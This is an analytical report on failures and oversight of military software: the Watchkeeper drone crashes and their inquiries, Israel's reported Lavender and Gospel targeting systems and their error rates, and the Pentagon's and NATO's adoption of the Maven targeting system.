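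The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how the software detected a landing. Two laser altimeters under the fuselage measured the distance to the ground. When they read less than one metre, the software began checking for the jolt of a touchdown. A touchdown pushes an aircraft upwards and makes its nose drop, so the software subtracted the rate at which the nose was rising, in degrees per second, from the change in vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared. It registered a touchdown if the result stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second.

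Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landing produces an upward jolt of 4 while the nose falls at 4 degrees a second. The result is 4 − (−4) = 8, which counts as a landing. If a drone in flight dips its nose at 10 degrees a second and its vertical acceleration changes by −2, the result is −2 − (−10) = 8 as well. The formula could not distinguish a landing from a sharp dive, so the design depended on the lasers to keep the test off until the drone was nearly on the ground.

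The software abandoned the approach and climbed away if it had not completed the landing within 2.8 seconds of starting to look for a touchdown. This time limit provided some protection, but the crew could disable it and every other automatic abort with a command called master override, which was meant for emergencies such as low fuel.

### Two crashes with the same flaw

On 16 October 2014 a civilian contractor crew was landing the drone WK031 at West Wales Airport, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal reported that the crew selected master override because they worried the wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and make the drone abort the landing. With the override on and the altimeters in doubt, the software began checking for touchdown at 20 metres above the runway instead of at one metre. A gust then moved the drone in a way that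 met the software's criteria for touchdown. The software registered a landing and moved the tail surfaces to press the nose wheel onto the runway, which sent the drone into the ground.

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew tried to land WK006 in fog at Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England. The laser beams reflected off cloud just below the drone. The flight data gives this sequence for the last approach:

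| Time | Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 | Lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres; software starts looking for a touchdown |
| 15:49:47.2 | over 325 | Drone pitches down to join its landing path; software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | over 325 | Time limit expires; master override blocks the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 | Software status changes to "on ground" and stays there |
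| 15:50:25.5 | 136 | Software detects bad laser readings and rejects both altimeters; override blocks another abort |
| 15:50:46.6 | about 20 | Software commands the nose down |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 | Drone hits the runway at 35 degrees nose down |

The lasers had an effective range of about 50 metres, according to their manufacturer, but the drone was at about 110 metres when the software first used them. Almost any reading they gave at that height would be wrong. The drone also measured its height by GPS and air pressure, but the software did not compare those measurements with the laser readings at that point. It later rejected the laser readings, 21 seconds before the fatal command, but kept the "on ground" status they had helped to produce.

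The automatic protection had worked on two earlier approaches that afternoon. Each time, the software started checking for touchdown while the drone was more than 300 feet up, timed out and aborted the landing. The crew saw a "land status timeout" message but did not know the landing logic well enough to work out what had happened. They selected master override less than three minutes after the second abort, although the drone had taken off with about 14 hours of fuel and had flown for less than five.

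The inquiry panel called this choice premature. An authorising officer in the cabin could have questioned it, but he had no specific training for his role and did not put on a headset. The drone then flew for 57 seconds with its software set to "on ground". The crew could still have aborted by hand. Their screens had briefly shown "air jump", the software's term for a bounce, and then "land status timeout" again, but only someone who knew the landing logic could have recognised that these messages indicated a false touchdown.

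WK006 had flown for almost 82 hours before that day. A failure rate averaged over those flights would have looked good, but in this cloud the software began checking for touchdown too early on all three approaches and registered a false touchdown on two. Because the same cloud affected all three approaches, they were not independent and don't give a reliable failure rate for fog in general.

### What Thales knew and what the Army accepted

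The drone received its release to service on 28 February 2014, more than three years after the Army had planned to have an initial operational capability. Software certification had taken longer than expected, and engineers had to correct safety-critical errors in the manuals. Even so, the release set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and the technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft.

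Thales had known about the fog problem since at least 2013. It had its own limits at West Wales Airport for cloud at the point where the landing sequence began, but it did not pass them on to the ministry's airworthiness official or to the Army crews at Boscombe Down. In comments on the WK006 inquiry, the director-general of the Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the weather instructions "woefully inadequate, misleading and difficult to determine". Because Thales had not shared its limits with the duty holders, none of them had assessed the fog problem and accepted the risk when the drone entered service.

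The Army crews had a procedure for landing in low cloud, which included switching off a ground-proximity warning that cloud could trigger falsely. Left on, that warning would have aborted all three approaches on 2 November. The panel found that routine use of the procedure had made landing in cloud seem normal. Crews were also working around a smaller known fault that mixed up two of the override commands, so selecting one applied the other.

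The ministry accepted the fault more deliberately after the WK031 crash. In February 2015 the Military Aviation Authority issued the crash inquiry's safety advice about the landing software. The ministry's project team for drones judged that the fault affected Watchkeeper's usefulness but did not increase the risk to life, since a drone that failed this way would probably crash on the runway. The team also thought the same weather was unlikely to recur. The Army resumed flying in March.

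The team was right that WK006 would hit the runway, and nobody was hurt. Its reasoning about the weather was much weaker. The gust in 2014 was only one way to trigger a false touchdown, and the team had not ruled out others. A year later, fog and a routine change of pitch triggered another. The director-general accepted that the risk to life had probably been low, but he thought the team had made an unusual judgement and that the decision belonged to the operating duty holder.

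Thales suggested several changes in 2015, including a physical wheel sensor and a version of master override that would not check for touchdowns. Work then stopped while the project team waited for the inquiry into WK031 to finish and Thales waited for instructions from the team. For several months that year the team had no independent safety adviser, and nobody who received safety advice was formally required to respond to it. The ministry published its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) in August, nine months after the second crash.

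The WK006 panel found three causes: cloud, the use of laser height too early in the approach, and flawed software logic. It also listed 11 contributory factors and made 39 further observations, many of them about supervision. The Army had identified 11 supervisory, safety and staff posts for which a Watchkeeper qualification was desirable, but nobody in those posts had one. Because the inquiry's purpose was to prevent a repeat, the panel addressed its recommendations to the holders of particular posts and blamed nobody by name. Its report shows which organisation failed at each step, but much less about individual responsibility than Haddon-Cave's did.

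### Three more crashes and an early retirement

Two more drones crashed in Cardigan Bay in February and March 2017, and the ministry grounded the rest of the fleet for four months. Janes reported that ice in an airspeed sensor had disrupted the flight controls in the February crash. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a later head of the safety authority, said that neither Thales nor the ministry fully understood how Watchkeeper worked. The public waited more than two years for the reports on these crashes.

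In June 2018 WK050 failed in the opposite way when it landed too far along the runway at West Wales Airport and its software did not register the touchdown, Forces News (2019) reported. Near the end of the runway it aborted the landing and took off again. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point. The crash weakened the project team's earlier argument, because it showed that a drone could leave the airfield when its software misread a landing. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on WK050 in response to a freedom of information request.

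By then crashes had wrecked five of the 54 Watchkeepers. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) reported that the programme had cost more than £1.2 billion, and cited a count from two years earlier of only 146 hours on active duty. In the UK Parliament's *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, a former manager of the programme put the cost in the billions and described Watchkeeper as still in delivery, in service and waiting for a midlife upgrade at the same time.

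In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence was still arranging support for Watchkeeper until 2027 (*Watchkeeper In-Service Support 2024*, 2024). That November it announced that it would retire the fleet by March 2025, as part of wider cuts to older equipment. The programme's poor return was due partly to the crashes and partly to its delays, during which smaller and cheaper drones had improved quickly.

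### Applying the model to AI

Watchkeeper's software was hand-written and had a detailed specification, which a learned model lacks. The panel could find the exact threshold that produced the false touchdown, but it needed the manufacturers' help. Elbit owned the specification, and panel members could read it only under supervision by Thales and its joint venture with Elbit. The director-general wrote that the panel never understood the system well enough to say whether other conditions could trigger the fault.

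Investigators could still replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the model, vary the conditions and count how often the error returned. That would give them a failure rate for those conditions, which may be more useful than explaining one failure. They would need the original inputs and outputs, and an exact copy of the model. WK006 had no crash-resistant flight recorder, and some of the crew's audio files were missing or corrupt, so future systems will need better records.

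A release to service is harder to adapt. Under *RA1021 Issue 6*, the operating duty holder has to understand the risks again after a design change, which may mean twelve times a year if engineers retrain a model every month. To show with 95% confidence that a new version falsely detects the ground in no more than 1% of foggy landings, testers would need about 300 foggy landings without a false detection, most of them probably in simulation.

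Simple checks outside the model would help more in some cases than in others. A rule to ignore any touchdown signal while GPS and air pressure both showed the drone above 50 metres would have prevented the WK006 crash, whether the landing software was hand-written or trained. But no instrument gives a similar independent check on whether a building is a military target.

### JSP 936

The ministry's main rules on AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive published in November 2024. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Duty holders and other safety officials keep their existing responsibilities, so an AI-enabled aircraft may have one officer responsible for ethical risk and another for risk to life. This division could work, but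 knowledge of Watchkeeper's limits in fog was lost between organisations that each had part of the responsibility.

The directive requires project teams to assess ethical risks and to gather evidence on the training data, testing, safety, security and human users throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need more senior approval. Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the quality of the evidence depends on the people who review it. The Nimrod safety case shows the danger of relying on reviewers who expect to approve.

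Incident reporting still depends mainly on the ministry's existing safety channels, which suit injuries, damage and near misses. An analyst's correction of a wrong label from an image classifier is the equivalent of WK006's two aborted landings. Somebody should count such corrections, even though there may seem to be nothing to report when nothing has crashed. JSP 936 did not create a separate investigator for AI failures or a public list of them.

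### The regulator's limits

The Defence Safety Authority belongs to the ministry whose equipment it investigates. The Military Aviation Authority confirmed Watchkeeper's airworthiness in September 2013, and by the time of the WK006 inquiry it was part of the Defence Safety Authority, which ran the inquiry. The panel could report directly to the ministry's top civil servant if it found a conflict of interest. This safeguard is useful but weaker than the separation in British civil aviation between accident investigators and the regulator. The authority's position did not stop it from criticising the ministry severely, but it had more trouble getting anybody to act on its advice.

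The regulator is also under pressure to approve equipment faster. The Defence Safety Authority's *Annual Assurance Report 2025/26* describes an urgent need to "introduce new systems at pace" while staffing problems persist. Watchkeeper was late partly because of software certification, which still did not find the flaw in the landing logic. More tests in bad weather might have saved both time and aircraft, but officials in a hurry could take the delay as a reason to certify less.

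Combat errors would be harder to investigate in this way. Investigators reached the wreck of WK006 about three hours after it crashed on a British runway, whereas the British inquiry into the lost Tornado had struggled to read American data. Unlike a crashed drone, software that recommends the wrong house leaves no wreckage of its own to reveal the failure, and the strike may destroy evidence of who was inside.

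The regulations also separate the dangers of operating an aircraft from the risks of a military operation, which *RA1022 Issue 6* makes the operational commander's responsibility. If a drone fell on a village because its landing software failed, the duty holder would be responsible, but a mistaken strike on the same village would probably fall to the operational commander and military police. The project team gave Watchkeeper's software fault a low priority because it endangered few people around the runway. An office that rates targeting software by the danger to its own users would give wrong recommendations an even lower priority, although people in the targeted building would bear nearly all the risk.

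## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli intelligence staff had checked Lavender, an AI system that lists suspected militants in Gaza, and found about one name in ten to be wrong. According to the magazine, the army then approved the lists for wide use. This is the best-known case of an army allegedly measuring an AI system's error rate and using the system anyway. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that any system decides who is a militant. Outsiders can check neither account, because the magazine relied on anonymous officers and the army has kept its records secret.

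### How the systems work

Lavender gives nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group (Abraham, *Lavender*, 2024). Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who wrote a June 2026 paper on Lavender with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, described how the system works in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Lavender combines phone records, locations, camera footage, payments, family ties and other surveillance data. Its engineers used positive-unlabelled learning, a technique for training a program with confirmed examples of only one class. They supplied data on known militants, and the program rated everyone else by statistical similarity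 to them. Because there was no list of confirmed civilians, the training data could not be used to measure how often the program misclassified civilians as militants, so someone had to check its output by hand. Rehak drew partly on the +972 investigation, so his account does not independently confirm it.

The officer who in April 2024 commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had written a book under a pen name about such "target machines". The book lists features that might raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Changing phones and moving become common among civilians in wartime, as they lose phones, lend them to relatives and flee their homes. A model trained on peacetime behaviour would probably raise more false alarms once the bombing began. The book does not mention Lavender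 by name, and Lavender's real features are secret.

A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. Rehak says it classifies them by use, from civilian to military, but that much less is known about it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the Israeli military credited it with finding combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. An earlier +972 report, summarised by The Conversation, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". The Gospel has no public error rate.

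### Approval two weeks into the war

In earlier wars, an Israeli officer who wanted to have a militant killed at home had to confirm that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he would be there. Staff could do this individually for a few dozen men. After 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, the army made every member of the military wing a target regardless of rank, Abraham reported.

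Political leaders also wanted more strikes. Ben Daniel's fiercely critical essay in +972, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army had attacked 15,000 targets.

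About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender names by hand and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For a suspected junior militant, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. This became the procedure after officers saw that Lavender was usually right, an experience that can quickly lead to automation bias.

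B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to someone else. The check would catch the mistake if his wife had the phone, but not if his son or brother did.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names, the reported peak of the list, in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, a hundred analysts would each have needed 370 hours, or roughly five weeks of ten-hour days, so real checks were possible if the army could wait that long. But B. described superiors shouting for more targets, and officers lowered the threshold on days when there weren't enough.

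Some officers defended the system. One thought a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, since people misidentify targets too, and Abraham gives no error rate for the manual process. But the manual process had covered only a few dozen senior men. Without Lavender, the army would probably have left most junior suspects alone while they were at home. The realistic alternative was therefore far fewer strikes, with whatever military disadvantage came from leaving those men alive.

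### Six officers and a film

Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They could know what instructions they had received and how long they spent on each name, but were less well placed to know what lawyers and commanders did later. Abraham does not say whether any of them had carried out the sample check. The number of sources varies by claim. Four gave the figure of 37,000, and two said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

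Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject in NAZA, a documentary that premiered in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers and intelligence staff and altered their faces and voices, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). In a statement carried in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026), the directors said they had already published some of the testimony in +972 and elsewhere. The 24 may therefore include some of the original six.

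One interviewee gave Lavender's margin of error as 15% and said it had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. That would mean 9,000 to 10,500 wrongly linked numbers. These figures may not contradict the earlier ones, because one person can have several phones and the threshold kept changing. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film rarely identifies a speaker's role, verifies little independently and gave the army no chance to respond. These criticisms are fair and make the 15% figure weaker evidence than the 2024 account of the sample.

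### The army's reply

The IDF told The Guardian, which had shared in the 2024 reporting, that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. According to the IDF, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition and the army's own further restrictions. The IDF said commanders then had to weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm for each target, using what they knew before the strike.

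The army also defended unguided bombs as standard weapons that aircraft computers release with high precision, and said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and equipment among civilians. It wrote that its policy of treating members of armed groups as lawful targets had not changed during the war, and it denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

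After the film came out, the IDF added that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the army. It issued a ten-page response on 1 October 2026. As Fabian reports in *Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous*, the army said that AI had never independently selected targets and that its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also said the interviewees mostly knew the early intelligence stages. In JNS's *No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm*, a military source described the later stages as planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a reassessment if new information arrives.

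Much of this describes the rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. Reviewers at later stages would catch a mistaken identity only if they looked at the evidence again. JNS's source said that lawyers review the intelligence as well as the plan, but B. said that once he had confirmed a man's sex, the only remaining step was to assess collateral damage.

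It is harder to accept the army's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The army may mean that a score only informs an analyst, which would fit its later, narrower statement that AI never selected targets *independently*. The distinction between a database and a target list also means little because, as Space War pointed out, Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. The 2024 reply did not mention the sample or the 90% figure.

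### Ten per cent of 37,000

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. The 10% is a share of the names Lavender marked, because the staff drew their sample only from those names. Since militants were a small part of the population, the 3,700 people would be only 0.16% of the roughly 2.27 million residents who were not militants.

The true number of wrong names could be well above or below 3,700. Only the first row of this table uses reported figures. The other rows use invented numbers to show how much each assumption affects the estimate.

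| Assumption | Share of names wrong | Wrong names out of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The reported 10% is exact | 10% | 3,700 |
| Staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong (95% confidence) | 7–14% | 2,600–5,200 |
| 10% of the first 20,000 names were wrong, and 30% of the next 17,000 | 19% | 7,100 |
| 10% had no link with Hamas, and a fifth of the rest were its civilian employees | 28% | 10,360 |

The third row reflects the changing threshold. When officers lower it, they add people who resemble known militants less, so the new names are more likely to be wrong than the old ones. A sample from the second week of the war is therefore weak evidence of the error rate on the list after it grew.

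The last row concerns the meaning of "militant". Abraham reports that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, but he also writes that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. Affiliation is a broader test, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included such workers in the training data. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted Lavender as correct when it wrongly marked a policeman as a militant.

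The checkers may also have made the same mistakes as Lavender. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the checkers probably had to judge many names from the same kinds of surveillance data that Lavender used. If a militant gave his phone to his brother but it was still registered in his name, both the program and the checker could misidentify the brother as the militant.

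The number of people wrongly attacked cannot be calculated from the number of wrong names alone, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army struck. B. spoke of "thousands" killed, not 37,000. The people struck were also not a random selection from the list. The army looked for men who came home at night, and a civilian is more likely to do that than a fighter in a tunnel. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, and the army could find 10% of the real militants at home but 30% of the men it had marked by mistake, it would attack 3,330 militants and 1,110 others. The error rate would then be 25% among the men attacked, compared with 10% on the list. One of the film's interviewees described a night on which bombs killed the families of several Hamas company commanders while the commanders were out fighting.

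### Machine error and permissive rules

The 10% figure also leaves out civilians whom the system classified correctly but who died in the strikes anyway. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If 1,000 bombs each destroy such a house and kill everyone inside, and 100 of the targets are mistakes, the dead are 900 militants and 10,100 civilians. With a perfect list, the army would spare the 100 wrong houses but still kill 9,000 civilians along with the same 900 militants.

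In this example, most of the harm comes from the human decision to bomb junior suspects at home. If Abraham's account is correct, that decision and the permitted number of civilian deaths mattered more than the error rate. But without Lavender, the army would not have had enough names to apply the policy on this scale. Three officers said that, to save expensive bombs, the army used only unguided ones against these men, and these often destroyed the whole house.

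UN figures, which do not depend on anonymous officers, offer some support for the claim that the army had a policy of bombing homes. More than half of the dead in the first month of the war, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families. The figures don't show how the army chose the homes. A family may have died because Lavender scored the father wrongly, because an officer had lowered the threshold that day, because software underestimated how many people were inside, or because a commander knew the number and accepted it.

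To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the target's score, the threshold in force, the evidence the analyst saw, the estimate of civilians and whatever the army learned afterwards. No such file is public. Overall casualty figures can't replace these records because they cover every weapon and every kind of operation. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 73,000 dead by the time of the film, and senior Israeli officers estimate that two to three civilians were killed for each fighter, according to The Times of Israel.

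### How the army investigates its strikes

Israeli units hold operational debriefings, which the law largely keeps confidential and out of court, as laws in other countries do for safety investigations. When an incident may involve a crime, a separate team of officers called the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism gathers material for the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, whose office decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The office also advises commanders on the law of targeting, so if a targeting rule was at fault, it might have to investigate its own advice.

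The reporting system is built for exceptional incidents, not for errors that the army expected in one case out of ten. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name and approved the wrong man may have followed his instructions exactly. The IDF points out that soldiers who witness a violation, including the film's interviewees, must report it, but these officers would have been reporting a procedure to the same army that had approved it.

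The army has sometimes acted quickly and publicly. Four days after drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024, it published a summary of its findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. Six of the dead were foreigners, and Lavender had no known role in the attack. But Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, counted 52 cases up to June 2025 in which the army had promised or conducted an inquiry, and 46 of them were unresolved or had closed without a finding of fault.

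In its October 2026 response the army said its assessments of strikes had led to reviews of "hundreds of incidents", Fabian reports. That total does not show how many involved a mistaken identity or how often Lavender had supplied the name. The army could publish both numbers without telling Hamas how the system works. A court would also need them to decide whether it is lawful to attack from a list with a known error rate.

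### Cloud and arms suppliers

Foreign suppliers could have asked for these numbers too. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli army had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources told them that the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes.

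After a new review, Microsoft announced on 25 September 2025 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. It cited its ban on mass surveillance of civilians, not the accuracy of any targeting system, and kept its other contracts, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision probably did little to change how the army chose targets. No public evidence shows whether Lavender ran on Azure.

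Governments that supplied weapons had more leverage, because an army at war has to keep replacing its bombs. The United States held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs in May 2024 over Israel's planned attack on Rafah, and President Trump released the shipment in January 2025. Britain suspended about 30 of roughly 350 export licences for Israel in September 2024 but largely exempted parts for the F-35 fighter. Germany stopped approving exports that Israel could use in Gaza in August 2025 and lifted the restriction that November. None of the three publicly made its supplies conditional on the error rate of a targeting system.

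The American government, Israel's main arms supplier, also lacked full information. In a May 2024 report to Congress, it judged it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had in some cases used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law, but said Israel had not provided complete information to verify whether particular strikes had involved those weapons.

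## How the Pentagon and NATO bought Maven and language models

Maven is the American military's main AI targeting system. It began as software for spotting objects in drone video. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects much less accurately than human analysts. Within about fifteen months of that report, the Pentagon had nearly tripled the ceiling of its main Maven contract, and NATO had bought its own version.

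The Pentagon was also buying large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. One seller, Anthropic, warned that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and refused to allow that use. The government then designated the company a national security risk.

### From drone video to every command

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven that year so that software could detect, label and follow objects in the footage. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later supplied the Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by Maven.

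Besides labelling video, the system now combines many intelligence feeds on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A user can turn an object on the map into a detection, pass it into a targeting workflow and choose among proposed ways to attack it. This can cut the time between finding a target and firing on it from hours to minutes.

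| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven |
| Early 2024 | Bloomberg reports that Maven is right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84% |
| May 2024 | Palantir wins a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, at first for five combatant commands |
| March 2025 | NATO buys its own version |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 |
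| March 2026 | The Pentagon orders Maven's conversion into a programme of record |

Maven had more than 20,000 active users by May 2025. By March 2026, it was in use at all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The contract ceilings are the most the Pentagon may spend, so Palantir may receive less.

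### What the 60% figure measures

Bloomberg reported figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of Maven's heaviest users. Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts. In bad conditions such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

The figures came without the number of images, the type of sensor or the distance, and they could mean two things. Maven may have found 60 of every 100 real tanks and missed the other 40, which would leave the army no worse off than if it had no software. Or 60 of every 100 objects it marked as tanks may have been tanks, and the other 40 were false alarms, any of which could be a harmless object such as a farmer's tractor.

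The figures are almost three years old, and the software they describe is older. Engineers have had time to retrain the models, so Maven may have become much more accurate, but the Pentagon has not published a newer overall figure. Officials attributed the higher contract ceiling of May 2025 to expected demand, not better accuracy. They may have seen good test results that remain unpublished.

An earlier Air Force test shows how far accuracy can fall when conditions change. Engineers had trained an experimental target recogniser to find a single surface-to-air missile viewed at a slant. Testers then used it to find several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its answers, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

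This was a hard test of a prototype, so the 25% doesn't show how accurate Maven or any other fielded system is. The 90% confidence score is more worrying because it gives an analyst a reason to move on, when a score that matched the real accuracy would have prompted a closer look. A unit that saved time by checking only low-confidence detections would skip the ones it most needed to check. HotHardware attributes the result to poor training, which is fair, but enemy missiles are hard to photograph from every angle, so other military recognisers will probably have the same gap in their training data.

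### Speed, scale and a human check

The buyers' case for Maven is that software can search everything and point analysts to the places worth a look. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argued in a public demonstration that people who watch screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things. This case does not require Maven to be better than an analyst at examining a single picture.

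An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly across 1,000 hours of video, and analysts, who are right 84% of the time, can watch only 100 hours. They will see 10 tanks and identify about 8. Now suppose Maven searches all the video and marks 100 objects, of which 60 are tanks. If the analysts check those 100 short clips instead, they will confirm about 50 tanks. That is about six times as many, even though Maven is less accurate than the analysts, because it searches ten times as much video as they can watch.

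The analysts will also approve some of the 40 false alarms. How many depends on the weather and on how carefully they check:

| Conditions | Checking | Tanks approved | False alarms approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Every detection | 50 | 6 | 11% |
| Good | Half accepted unseen | 55 | 23 | 30% |
| Bad | Every detection | 25 | 11 | 31% |
| Bad | Half accepted unseen | 28 | 41 | 60% |

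The table assumes that in bad conditions 30 of the 100 marked objects are tanks, that analysts are still right 84% of the time in snow, and that they don't tend to make the same mistakes as the software. All three assumptions favor the system. Even so, skipping half the checks in good weather hurts the results about as much as snow does. Approving a detection only starts the targeting process, so later reviewers may still catch a mistake.

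The published evidence for the buyers' argument concerns speed. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024. She reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison counts the targets the staff processed without measuring how many were correct.

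In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. She also said that software the command had tried for recommending weapons and attack plans frequently fell short of human planners. The command did not publish the share of detections that its analysts rejected, although counting rejections would have been an easy way to measure Maven's accuracy in use.

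Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing because people liked it. That popularity is weaker evidence, because users can tell whether software saves them time but may never learn that a target they approved was wrong.

### A programme of record after nine years

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record. This status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the change would also "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear accountability for performance. By then, commanders were already using Maven in the war with Iran.

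Feinberg gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September. They could adjust the timetable if a task would delay Maven's delivery to users. The Pentagon declined to discuss the transition with DefenseScoop, citing operational security.

In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said the services had not set up formal training because they were waiting for Maven to become a programme of record. But she also thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had so little structure, and that making it a programme of record earlier would have slowed it down. Engineers who can change software weekly in response to users may well correct faults faster than a formal programme would. They still need somebody to measure whether the changes reduce errors, and training should have come before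 Maven reached 20,000 users.

Under the new arrangement, the Pentagon's AI office will run Maven, and the under secretary for research and engineering will take over as authorising official, the person who accepts a system's security risks. The AI office has reported to that under secretary since August 2025, so one organisation will both run the programme and accept those risks. Feinberg could have asked the Pentagon's test office for independent trials of Maven's accuracy, but that office had recently lost most of its civilian posts.

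A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven's purpose might also change, from suggesting targets for people to review to serving as the platform on which commanders direct their forces. The official believed that making it the military's single command platform would lock the Pentagon into Palantir's product for a decade. A detector that is right 60% of the time can be useful for directing an analyst's attention but too unreliable to base an order to fire on. If the Pentagon expands Maven's role, it should therefore require higher accuracy, and set that requirement while it can still credibly threaten to buy another product.

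### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO bought its version, Maven Smart System NATO, on 25 March 2025. The alliance called the purchase one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from setting out the requirement to signing the contract. When NATO announced the purchase in April, its operational headquarters in Belgium planned to start using the system within 30 days to combine intelligence, targeting and planning.

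NATO's announcement did not mention competing bids, give a price or include test results. Six months is enough time to compare existing products on recorded data, so NATO may have done some testing. It could also draw on the experience of American units in Europe, which had used Maven for years. But the most relevant public figure was the drop below 30% in bad conditions, which matters to NATO because its long northern border with Russia gets snow. NATO has not disclosed whether its version uses the same recognition models or how they perform in winter.

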